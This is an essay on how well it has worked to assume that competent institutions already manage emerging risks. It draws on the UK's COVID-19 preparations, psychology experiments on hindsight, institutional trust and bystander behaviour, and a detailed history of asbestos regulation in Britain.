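# The track record of assuming that competent institutions are already managing an emerging risk

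## What the assumption claims and how its record can be scored

Deference by default means acting as if a competent institution is already managing a risk, without having checked. People treat most dangers this way, from bad wiring to contaminated food, and seldom regret it. The habit is harder to defend for an emerging risk, a possible harm whose size or reality is still disputed and for which rules are new or missing. Institutions have handled some emerging risks well and others disastrously. Their record matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on oversight of artificial intelligence.

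A well-documented example comes from the British government in the first weeks of COVID-19. On 25 January 2020 Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, texted Matt Hancock, the health secretary, to ask how far he had looked into preparations for "something terrible like Ebola or a flu pandemic". Hancock answered that "we've got full plans up to and including pandemic levels" and that his department was stress-testing them. Cummings replied "Great", added that his own reading about flu preparations worried him, and did not pursue it. Sixteen months later he read these messages out to members of parliament and estimated that a proper check would have taken one Saturday, with the documents on a table and outside experts in the room (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2021). By his account, Downing Street discovered that the plans were hollow only at the end of February.

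Hancock has since conceded, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023), that the plans "were not adequate". In 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, called that belief "dangerously mistaken" in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024). Officials had planned for influenza, the only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had ever properly tested it. All this could have happened without anyone lying. Hancock denied misleading his colleagues, as Markson (2025) reported in *Covid Inquiry*, and a minister can pass on in good faith an assurance that he has not checked.

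### Five claims in one

Anyone who says that a risk is in hand is making five claims about the world:

1. Some institution knows of the risk.
2. It has authority over the risk.
3. It has the information and the staff to act.
4. It has reason to act, because inaction would cost it something or because its duty is clear.
5. It will act in time.

Some of these claims were true of Britain in January 2020 and others were false. The government knew about the risk of a pandemic, which was at the top of its risk register. It had the authority to act, though Hallett found the emergency-planning structures "labyrinthine". It lacked the means, because the country had no test-and-trace system that could expand quickly in a major outbreak. Its reason to act was weaker than it looked from outside. Cummings testified that the prime minister still regarded the virus as a scare story in February. Hancock's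 reply mostly concerned the first claim, but Cummings took it as an answer to all five.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, the AI risk writer Yudkowsky (2006) warned against this kind of reassurance, in which somebody says not to worry because of A, B, C, D and E, and the failure of any one of them brings the danger back. People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen. If each of the five claims is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59%. In practice the claims are linked, because an agency with strong legal powers usually has staff and data too. That raises the figure, though never above 90%. If the failures tend to occur in different cases, the figure can be as low as 50%.

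More than one institution may be monitoring a risk, which improves the odds. If two agencies each had a 59% chance of coping and failed independently, both would fail only about one time in six. But agencies often read the same reports and listen to one another. Cummings told the committee that none of Public Health England, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the American Centers for Disease Control had raised great alarm in January, so a second and third opinion added little.

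His testimony also mixes two kinds of trust that need different evidence: trust in an institution's judgment that a danger is small, and trust that it is managing a danger it admits. Officials who were reassured by the WHO's calm were relying on a judgment about the virus. News about the virus could overturn that judgment, and the WHO's declaration of an international emergency on 30 January should have done so. When Cummings accepted Hancock's "full plans", he was relying on a claim about Britain's own preparations, which no news from Wuhan could confirm. To check that claim, he needed to see the plan, the budget and the results of the last exercise.

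Outsiders are usually worse at assessing the hazard than at assessing the preparations. Cummings admitted that he could not follow the epidemiological models, and he sent a physicist, Ben Warner, to the scientific advisers' meetings in his place. But someone without technical training can still ask when anybody last rehearsed the plan.

### Why deference is often sensible

People drink tap water without testing it first. The supplier employs chemists who test it, a regulator can punish the supplier, and laboratories take samples all year round. Severe contamination makes people ill within days, so mistakes are noticed quickly. All five claims hold well enough here, and a household that built its own laboratory would be wasting its money. The same is true of bridges and prescription drugs. Nobody has the time to check every risk or could acquire the knowledge to do so, so societies divide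 the work among specialists and everyone else trusts their results.

A legal rule helps to decide when to check up on an institution instead of trusting it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, describe the test of reasonable care that the American judge Learned Hand formulated in 1947, under which a precaution is worth taking if its burden B is smaller than the probability of the injury P multiplied by the loss L. Checking up on an institution is also a precaution, but it may change nothing, so P × L must be multiplied by the chance c that the check leads to a better outcome. Checking is therefore worthwhile when B < P × L × c.

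For most people c is close to zero. A commuter in Leeds who spent that January studying the national pandemic strategy could not have improved it, though they might have taken different precautions at home. Deferring was reasonable for the commuter but much less so for Cummings, who could have had the documents brought to him. Seniority raises c, but the people with the most power to check also hear the most confident assurances.

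B is also larger than it seems in hindsight. Investigators traced the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a rubber seal that stiffened in the cold, and there had been warning signs about the seals. Yudkowsky points out that preventing the disaster would have meant attending to every warning that looked equally severe at the time, not only the one that proved right. People also defer for other reasons, such as the calm of those around them, but the argument from B would hold even if they were perfectly rational.

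### The four results

To score the assumption's record, we can first sort past cases by whether the risk was real and whether institutions acted on it.

| | Institutions acted | Institutions did not act, or acted too late |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk was real** | *Managed in time.* In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held back approval of the sedative thalidomide for want of safety data. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. | *False negative.* Public health scientists warned against lead in petrol in the 1920s. Motorists in most countries were still buying it in the 1980s. |
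| **The risk was not real** | *False positive.* From 1977 American law required a cancer warning on foods containing saccharin, after tests on rats. Later research showed that the mechanism did not carry over to people, and Congress dropped the warning in 2000. | *Rightly left alone.* In 2008 objectors went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, fearing that it would create a black hole. The machine started up and no such harm followed. |

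The terms "false negative" and "false positive" follow the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), except that a false negative here includes late action on a real risk as well as no action.

"Managed in time" means that the institution acted early enough to prevent most of the harm that could still be avoided. This excludes harm that is already unavoidable when the first good evidence arrives. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, appears decades after a person inhales the dust, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) projected that many thousands of Europeans would die of it over the following fifty years. A regulator taking office in 2001 could not have undone the exposures behind those deaths, so it would be unfair to count the deaths against that regulator.

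"Most" is harder to assess, because that requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) calls the response of Britain's four governments "too little, too late", and cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. A verdict on "most of the harm" depends instead on how many people a working system of testing and tracing would have saved had it existed in January 2020, and that number is probably larger.

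When an institution averts a danger, the result looks the same as if the danger had never existed, because nothing happens in either case. Yudkowsky quotes the essayist Nassim Taleb, who points out that the costs of prevention are easy to add up, but it is hard to tell whether a measure worked or merely coincided with a period when nothing would have happened anyway. Distinguishing a success from a false alarm requires independent evidence about the hazard, such as the injuries thalidomide caused in other countries.

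### Judging deference by what people could know

The table scores institutions. The people who trusted them should be judged separately, because their trust could have been careless or sensible whether the result was good or bad.

Most people find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 people about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician, or in another version the man himself, decides to go ahead. Participants then read that the operation had either succeeded or failed, and rated the decision from −3 to 3. When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, though the odds were identical. The gap persisted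 among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

They may have been too strict. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that an outcome can tell a court something about the quality of the decision behind it, and that judges have been inconsistent about when to admit it. Suppose, for illustration, that diligent institutions fail on one real risk in ten and negligent ones on six in ten. An observer who thought an institution 90% likely to be diligent should lower that to 60% after seeing it fail, which still leaves diligence more likely than negligence.

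Hindsight bias is a related error about probability, in which people who know how something ended judge the ending to have been more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how this affects judgments of negligence. They gave 76 Stanford students half an hour of testimony about a city deciding whether to pay a drawbridge operator through the winter, in case ice or a loose barge jammed under the bridge and flooded the riverbank. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so by Hand's rule the expense made sense if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the students who heard the evidence as a planning question, 24% would have hired the operator, while 57% of those who heard it as a lawsuit after a flood said the city should have. The judge also instructed some of the second group to think of ways events might have turned out differently,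 but 56% of them found against the city, so the instructions made practically no difference.

Expert bodies have faced this sort of judgment in court. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes a 2012 case in which a court sentenced Italian earthquake experts to six years in prison for failing to warn the city of L'Aquila before a quake that killed 300 people. An appeal court later overturned the scientists' convictions.

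The size of the bias is less settled than its fame suggests. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiment in 1975, and FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. Kamin and Rachlinski's sample was small, and their two groups differed in setting as well as in knowledge, since a trial, unlike a planning hearing, invites people to assign blame. Still, the bias has turned up in surgeons and nurses as well as students, and guarding against it takes little effort.

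Warnings about hindsight bias seem to work better when people read them before the facts. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) gave 132 people a short account of an injury and asked how likely the defendant's conduct had been to cause it. Those who read a warning before the account put the likelihood at 41.9% on average, against 56.0% for the rest. In earlier studies, most warnings failed when given after the facts. Conklin had no group that judged the conduct without knowing of the injury, so those who were warned may have overcorrected or simply done what the warning suggested. The result still gives some support to deciding how to judge a case before looking at its outcome.

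For historical cases, a decision date is a chosen past date at which deference is judged using only what was public by then. Documents that a company kept in its safe count against the company, but not against a citizen who could not have read them. Cummings's remark about how he should have spent the Saturday must also be discounted for hindsight, because he made it knowing how events had turned out. The text messages need no such discount, since he and Hancock wrote them at the time.

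Five case histories have eight decision dates between them.

| Case | Decision date | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1931 | Britain made its first rules on asbestos dust |
| | 1964 | American researchers published findings on cancer in insulation workers |
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | Chemists first warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone |
| | 1984 | Last full year before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole |
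| Recombinant DNA | 1975 | Biologists met at Asilomar, California, to debate the safety of combining genes from different organisms |
| Financial derivatives | 1998 | A US regulator asked whether privately traded derivatives needed new rules |
| Pandemics | October 2019 | The first Global Health Security Index ranked countries' preparedness |
| | January 2020 | The WHO declared an international emergency |

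Whoever picks the dates at which the assumption is judged already knows how each case turned out, and their choice can bias the result. A late date makes the warnings look obvious, while an early one makes almost any trust in institutions look reasonable. Judging the same risk at two dates shows how much the result depends on the choice.

Using decision dates does not prevent selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they ended badly or well. People are easily persuaded by a lopsided sample, as an experiment quoted in the One Useful Thing newsletter post *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* shows. Researchers showed people examples of successful company founders and asked them to bet on whether graduates or dropouts do better. Of those shown only graduates, 87% bet on graduates, compared with 32% of those shown only dropouts. Scholars make the same mistake.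 In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in her field on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the answers changed for all three.

Counting failures of oversight has the same problem, because inquiries and historians examine disasters but rarely the dangers that an agency dealt with quietly. Even the European Environment Agency's collection consists mostly of false negatives. There is also no neutral set of cases to use instead. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case-study research, notes that disputes about selection bias are often about the right frame of comparison. Forecasters call that frame the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable to the one in question. Asbestos, ozone and the other three cases are well known largely because of how they ended, so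 a tally of the five cases would not give a reliable base rate, meaning how often institutions cope across comparable risks. Studied individually, the cases can show which of the assumption's five claims failed and whether an outsider could have noticed at the decision date.

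## Experiments on why people think a problem is in hand

Some people trust an institution because they have seen it work well, but others trust it for reasons unrelated to its performance and would trust it just as much just before a disaster. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, looked for this second kind of trust in five studies with 512 students and other adults in Canada and the United States.

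Shepherd and Kay proposed a chain of cause and effect. People who cannot understand an issue feel dependent on the government to deal with it. Doubting something they depend on is uncomfortable, so they come to trust the government more, and then avoid information that might upset that trust. Avoidance keeps them uninformed, which could start the cycle again, though Shepherd and Kay did not track participants over time. They drew on two theories in social psychology. According to system justification theory, people are motivated to defend the social and political order they live under. According to compensatory control theory, people who feel they lack control over their lives put more faith in an outside power, such as God or the government.

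### Jargon and trust

In Study 1, 48 undergraduates read about two experimental energy sources, plasma toroid fusion and electrodynamic fusion. Some read a plain description and others a version full of jargon. Everyone then read the same short note about Canada's energy agencies and rated, from 1 to 9, how much they trusted the agencies to manage each source. Those given the jargon understood less, as intended, but trusted the agencies more, with an average of 6.31 against 5.39. The difference of 0.61 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen reader of the jargon would trust the agencies more than a randomly chosen reader of the plain description about two times in three.

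Both groups had the same information about the agencies, so evidence of competence cannot explain the difference. Shepherd and Kay argue that a more complex technology should, if anything, lower people's confidence that anyone can manage it. But the participants may have been reasoning sensibly, since dense jargon suggests that a subject needs specialists, and the note mentioned that scientists worked at the agencies.

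Study 2 gives some reason to doubt that explanation. In it, 46 students read about cellulosic biofuel, and the jargon again raised trust, from 4.53 to 5.37. It also raised support for letting politicians, rather than scientists and engineers, make the final decisions on energy, from 3.37 to 4.17. If the jargon had convinced students that the subject needs specialists, it would probably have lowered that support. The students who read the jargon were also more inclined to see the public as dependent on the government, which statistically accounted for part of their extra trust.

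The design can show that confidence may rise without any news about the institution. If so, a calm public is weak evidence that a risk is under control. Neither study shows that the students were wrong to trust the agencies, because nobody measured how well the agencies would have managed fusion power. The 6.31 may have been too high, or the 5.39 too low.

Both samples were small. In Study 1 the gap in trust was 0.92 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.81, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. Even if the true gap were 0.92 points, a study of 48 people would find a statistically significant difference only a little more than half the time, and two such studies would both find one less than a third of the time. Shepherd and Kay may have been lucky, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate its size.

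### Not wanting to know

The later studies dealt with avoidance. In Study 3, 163 Americans rated how complex they found the management of energy resources, then read that the country had either 240 or 40 years of recoverable oil left. People who found the subject more complex were keener to "turn a blind eye" to it, but the link was clear only among those who read the 40-year figure, for whom knowing more would have been most useful. That difference between the groups barely reached statistical significance. Shepherd and Kay also measured perceived complexity here instead of varying it, so the link may arise because people who dislike bad news find more things complicated.

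Study 4 involved 197 Americans in early 2011, as the economy was recovering from recession. Participants read either a blogger's plain description of the economy or a textbook's account of it as a "complex, nonlinear dynamic system", then rated how much they would like to read various articles. Among those hardest hit by the recession, the textbook account reduced interest in articles with negative or vague titles but not in those with positive ones. This fits the idea that people were protecting their faith in the government, since a separate panel had judged the negative titles most likely to challenge that faith. But among people whom the recession had hardly affected, the textbook account increased interest in the articles with negative titles.

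Study 5 tested the whole chain at once, with 58 Canadians in the spring of 2010. Participants read similar descriptions of the economy and then ticked what they could do to get through the recession, from growing food to walking dogs. Fewer ticks meant a greater sense of helplessness. Participants then answered questions about dependence, trust and avoidance.

| Average result in Study 5 | Plain description | Complex description | Effect size (d) |
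|---|---|---|---|
| Actions people felt able to take (out of 18) | 7.23 | 5.07 | 0.74 |
| Dependence on the government (1–9) | 3.64 | 4.83 | 0.66 |
| Trust in the government (1–9) | 3.66 | 4.94 | 0.75 |
| Wish to avoid economic news (1–7) | 2.40 | 3.12 | 0.72 |

All four results were in the predicted direction. But average trust after the complex description was 4.94, just below the middle of the scale. The description changed the average response from distrust to roughly neutral, well short of believing that the government had the recession under control.

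The order of the links is also uncertain. Because Shepherd and Kay assigned the descriptions at random, they can conclude that complexity caused each of the four changes. But their claim that dependence produced trust and trust produced avoidance rests on correlations among 58 people. Their proposed order fitted the data better than two alternatives they tried, although the fit was poor by one common measure (a root-mean-square error of 0.12, where statisticians usually want less than 0.10).

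In their follow-up, *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters*, Shepherd and Kay (2014) started with confidence instead of confusion, and looked at the economic crisis and the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. When people saw the government as competent and able to act, they were less inclined to learn about the crisis or become involved. Losing interest is sensible for most people, as it was for the commuter in Leeds who left the pandemic strategy alone. It is more dangerous when their confidence came from confusion, because they then stop looking at the information that could correct it.

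Neal, Shockley and Schilke (2016), in *The "Dark Side" of Institutional Trust*, point out that an institution could exploit this by deliberately making an issue look complicated so that the public leaves it alone, though they document no case of this. In an experiment they describe, people made less effort to check a confident adviser's accuracy when the information was hard or expensive to get. Cummings was in much the same position when Hancock assured him that Britain had "full plans".

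### Leaving it to other bystanders

People also leave problems to one another. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley began studying this after newspapers wrongly reported that 38 witnesses had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without helping. According to *Experimental Research*, a chapter in an online textbook from Thompson Rivers University, only six eyewitnesses testified at the trial, none of them had realised that the attack was lethal, and some witnesses reportedly called the police. Because the newspaper story was so inaccurate, the evidence for this behaviour has to come from the experiments.

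In the best-known experiment, smoke began to enter a room while participants were filling in a questionnaire. According to the online essay *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of people who were alone reported the smoke, but somebody reported it in only 38% of groups of three participants. If each person in a group had been as likely to report it as a person alone, about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³) would have done so. When the others in the room were actors who ignored the smoke, only one participant in ten reported it. Latané and Darley wrote that the rest "coughed, rubbed their eyes, and opened the window" (quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*).

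In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) prevented participants from seeing how others reacted. Students sat in separate rooms, talking over an intercom, and heard one of the group apparently have an epileptic seizure. The voices they heard were recordings. Of those who believed they alone could hear him, 85% went for help before his microphone cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. Each person feels less of the duty to act, expects less of the blame, and can reason that "somebody else must be doing something".

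The students who stayed in their rooms were not reassured, though their behavior was very close to deference by default. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was being looked after. Darley and Latané thought that these students had never decided against helping and were still hesitating, which looks the same as trust from outside.

The two experiments also show different mistakes about risk. In the smoke-filled room, other people's calm made the situation seem safe. In the intercom experiment, everyone could hear the danger, and the likely mistake was assuming that somebody else was dealing with it. Officials can make the same mistake when they assume a risk is another agency's job.

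Surprisingly, having a better-qualified bystander made no difference. In one variation, five students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five still went for help. The sample is too small to settle much, but it offers no evidence that people hold back because an expert is present.

A victim needs only one bystander to help. If each of *n* bystanders has a probability *P* of helping, and they act independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With five people who each have a 31% chance of helping, that is 84%, almost the same as with one person who has an 85% chance. Help from the group would come later, however. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone bystander would have acted about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have. With an emerging risk, a similar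 delay can count as failure.

Later research gives a more favorable picture of bystanders. The article *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, and the presence of others sometimes made people more likely to step in. It also cites a study of security-camera footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, where somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. According to the podcast Skeptoid, intervention was most likely when the most people were present.

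The footage contradicts the laboratory results less sharply than it seems to. If each of fifteen onlookers has only a 15% chance of stepping in, there is still a 91% chance that at least one will. Street fights are also easy to recognise, and any passer-by can try to pull two people apart. An emerging risk is usually more like the smoke, slow and open to innocent explanations. Often only a body with legal powers can stop it, so a large number of worried observers helps less if none of them has those powers.

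### Attempts to repeat the findings

Experiments supporting compensatory control theory have been hard to replicate. Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008), in *God and the government*, reported three experiments in which people who felt less in control gave more support to outside systems such as government and religion. One finding, from groups of just nine people, was that recalling an event outside their control strengthened people's belief in a controlling God. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay (2018), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated that experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found no effect in either country.

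The failure does not disprove the theory, because the memory task did not change how much control people felt they had over their lives, so the supposed cause was missing. The experiment also concerned God, not government. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 55 studies on the wider theory that found a small to moderate average effect (r = 0.24). The effect was still 0.19 after other researchers corrected for missing studies.

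The record for system justification is no better. *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, covers the claim that disadvantaged people defend the system more than others do. A large test across many countries mostly found no such effect or the opposite. Another FORRT entry, *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, lists a failed attempt in Japan to reproduce the effects of threatening people's faith in their society. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (Jylhä, Kim and colleagues, 2024) repeated, with 567 people, a study of whether supporters of the status quo respond better to environmental appeals that promise to preserve it, and found limited and mixed evidence that they do. These results lower confidence in the theory behind Shepherd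 and Kay's jargon experiment, but none of the studies repeated the experiment itself.

In the closest large test, *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024), Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues asked 1,070 people about 33 risks. An influential study of 90 students, published in 2000, had found that trust in the authorities goes with seeing less danger only among people who feel uninformed. Pauer and colleagues found the link at every level of knowledge, and it was slightly stronger among people who felt well informed. In unplanned analyses, it was also slightly stronger among people who felt they lacked personal control, which gives compensatory control theory a little support.

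Their data also pose a problem for Shepherd and Kay. People who felt better informed trusted the authorities very slightly more, not less (r = 0.06), and people who felt more in control also trusted them more, with a clearer correlation (r = 0.27). These correlations compare different people, so they don't rule out that a page of jargon briefly raises a given person's trust. But they suggest that confusion and helplessness are not the main reasons some people trust the authorities more than others do.

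The participants, mostly young and many of them students, also did not assume that the authorities had every danger under control. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence was 5.3 for firefighting and 5.1 for surgery, but only 2.8 for social media and 2.6 for climate change.

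## Case history: asbestos

British asbestos workers in the 1930s had good reasons to trust the authorities. A law regulated the dust in their factories, and government doctors examined many of them every year. But workers kept dying of asbestos disease for decades, as did builders, shipyard workers and others the law had never covered.

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid and can be spun into yarn. The dust causes three main diseases: asbestosis, lung cancer and mesothelioma. Asbestosis scars the lungs and makes people increasingly short of breath. Both it and lung cancer usually follow ten or more years of exposure. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, can result from a few months of exposure but takes about forty years to appear.

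### Thirty years of warnings

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported the "evil effects" of asbestos dust, which looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, treats her report as the early warning, meaning the first public, reasoned claim that an activity may cause serious harm. Deane also saw why the harm would be hard to prove. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has a few old workers who seem to thrive, and that only death statistics could show what had happened to their workmates. Inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect those statistics.

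In 1906 a London physician, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient with badly scarred lungs. The man had said that ten people were working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray added that, from what he had heard, employers now took considerable trouble to keep down the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. Nobody checked the story of the nine deaths or examined the people still working at the factory.

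The Home Office, which was responsible for factory safety, investigated asbestos in 1910 and 1911. It studied 40 workers and found no evidence of a serious hazard, according to *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis* (Regan, 1971). This was weak reassurance, because the industry was young and the disease develops slowly. A second inquiry in 1917 found nothing new. By 1918, however, insurers in the United States and Canada, who would lose money if they misjudged the risk, were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

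Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, defends the inspectors against the charge that they ignored the early warnings, which were a few lines in very long documents. Asbestos took up fewer than six lines in the 536 pages of the 1899 factory report, and as late as 1929 a chest specialist could find no mention of it in the standard works on lung disease. Bartrip argues that historians have collected these scattered remarks with the benefit of hindsight. He is persuasive about what an ordinary reader could have known, but the Home Office is harder to excuse, because Murray had given its inquiry a specific lead that would have taken little effort to follow up.

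### The survey and the law

Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of the Turner Brothers asbestos factory in Rochdale, died in 1924 with asbestos particles in her scarred lungs. Four years later, doctors in Glasgow reported scarring in another asbestos worker's lungs, and this time they could rule out other causes. The Home Office sent Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, to investigate, and later sent Charles Price, an engineer.

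*Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) estimated that about 2,200 people worked in nearly pure asbestos dust. Merewether examined 363 of them and found definite fibrosis, or scarring, in 95 (26.2%). The share rose steeply with years in the industry.

| Years employed | Workers examined | With fibrosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
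| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Merewether had deliberately chosen a high proportion of long-serving workers. After correcting for this, he put the rate among all workers in these processes at just under one in eight. But with one exception he examined only people who were at work that day, so he missed those who had already left because they were ill. The last row of the table covers only 21 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. The overall pattern is still hard to explain by anything except the dust.

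The Asbestos Industry Regulations, the first of their kind in the world, came into force in March 1932 and required exhaust ventilation for the dustiest factory processes. The government also introduced annual medical examinations and compensation for asbestosis. Merewether and Price expected energetic dust control to greatly reduce the disease within about ten years, and said the only reliable test of success would be the examination records.

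The new rules had two serious gaps, the first of which was work on board ships. Merewether and Price had named the insulation of ships' boilers and pipes as a use of asbestos, but they had not examined the workers who did this because they wanted to isolate the effect of pure asbestos dust. They did not know how many people breathed the dust in any amount, and thought that finding out would not be "of any particular value". Officials then left shipboard work out of the regulations, saying the requirements could not be applied there.

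The other gap was in the factories. Spinners worked in less dust than most workers and fell ill later, but after about fifteen years their rate of fibrosis was high too. Merewether therefore wanted dust levels brought below those of the spinning rooms. A committee of inspectors and manufacturers instead set its "dust datum" at the level in well-run flyer-spinning rooms, and called for precautions only where the air was dustier. Flyer spinning may have been cleaner than the average room in the survey, but nobody had shown that it was safe.

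Trade union representatives noticed both gaps. In July 1931 they asked the Home Office to require ventilation in ship refitting and to include flyer spinning. Duncan Wilson, the deputy chief inspector, turned down the first request as impractical and the second as unnecessary and sure to provoke employers. The unions settled for smaller concessions, such as overalls.

### How the scheme worked in practice

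*Protecting the Workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998) reconstructs the medical scheme from the files of Turner & Newall, the parent company of Turner Brothers. Doctors examined only people who worked in "scheduled areas", which excluded about half the workforce at Rochdale and the laggers who fitted insulation elsewhere. When Merewether found in 1932 that packers and storekeepers were also at risk, the manufacturers met to "arrange an organised line of resistance" and persuaded the government not to extend the scheme.

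Even in the scheduled areas, the doctors rarely intervened. In the first year they carried out 1,516 examinations and found 32 people (about 2%) totally disabled by asbestosis. The survey's corrected figures would suggest nearly 200 people with some fibrosis. The two counts measure different things, since the doctors suspended people only when it was dangerous for them to keep working, and they warned that suspensions did not show how common the disease was. But they X-rayed only about one worker in ten. By 1948, at least 41 Turner & Newall workers whom the doctors had never suspended had died of asbestosis or its complications, including James Grindrod, a Rochdale weaver who passed his examination in 1933 and died the same year.

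Years later a company medical officer said that the examinations had given employees "a false sense of security". The examinations also made the disease look rarer than it was. Up to 1948 Turner & Newall spent about £73,000 on examinations and compensation, roughly 0.5% of its after-tax profits over the period, so it had little financial reason to do more.

Enforcement was just as light. Gee and Greenberg, citing a campaigning book from 1979, count two prosecutions under the regulations between 1931 and 1968. Inspectors generally preferred persuasion to prosecution, so the low count alone does not prove neglect. But in the 1970s the parliamentary ombudsman investigated enforcement at Acre Mill, an asbestos factory in Yorkshire, and strongly criticised the inspectors.

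### The cancers

Doctors began reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s, and Germany made it a compensable disease in 1943. In Britain, Turner Brothers relied on in-house studies by a company doctor who admitted he knew nothing about statistics. In 1953 the company asked an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to study its Rochdale workers. Those exposed for at least twenty years had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to stop him from publishing, but his paper appeared in 1955.

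Doll also wrote that asbestosis and the lung cancer linked to it were becoming less common as fewer workers had spent long years in pre-1933 conditions. Although this sounded like good news about the regulations, no study in 1955 could have shown whether work under them was safe, because lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years to appear and hardly anyone had yet worked that long under the new rules alone.

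Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". If a disease takes 25 years to develop and factories become a little cleaner every year, the deaths counted today come from the dust of 25 years ago, and a manufacturer can truthfully say that conditions have improved since then. By the time anyone can tell whether those improved conditions are safe, conditions have improved again and the manufacturer can repeat the answer. Murray passed on a version of this argument in 1906. At a conference in New York in 1964, researchers studying the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory suggested that the hazards to life there might have been "completely eliminated". In each case people treated the existence of precautions as evidence that they worked.

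Employers also controlled much of the evidence. Historians can read Turner & Newall's files mainly because an American bank sued the company over asbestos in its skyscraper and copied a million documents. *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology* (Tweedale, 2007) argues that the British industry exploited epidemiology and so obscured the disastrous results of exposure.

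The link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a normally rare cancer, was harder to dismiss. In 1960, the pathologist J. C. Wagner and his colleagues in South Africa reported that all but two of 47 people with the disease had earlier contact with asbestos. For some, the only contact was playing on mine waste as children. In London, Muriel Newhouse studied 76 cases from hospital records. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

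The American physician Irving Selikoff could not get company records, so he used a trade union's. In 1964 he reported on 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years of exposure, of whom 339 had asbestosis. Their rate of lung cancer was seven times normal. The Australian Asbestos Network's *Medical History* points out that these people used asbestos products but did not work in the asbestos industry. In Britain, the asbestos rules had excluded many insulation workers since 1931.

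### The ban and the deaths

Britain did not replace its 1931 regulations until 1969. According to The Independent, the new ones aimed only to prevent asbestosis, and their dust limit was based on a single Turner & Newall study that one of the men behind it later called inadequate. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one in ten workers would develop asbestosis at the permitted level. Pressure from newspapers, television documentaries and victims' families continued through the 1970s and 1980s, and the government tightened the rules several times. In 1999, 101 years after Deane's report, it banned all asbestos.

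People are still dying from asbestos they inhaled in the intervening decades. *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026) puts the toll at around 5,000 deaths a year. Provisional figures show 2,146 deaths from mesothelioma in 2024. Statisticians estimate that asbestos causes about as many lung cancer deaths, though they cannot count these individually. Another 503 death certificates mentioned asbestosis without mesothelioma.

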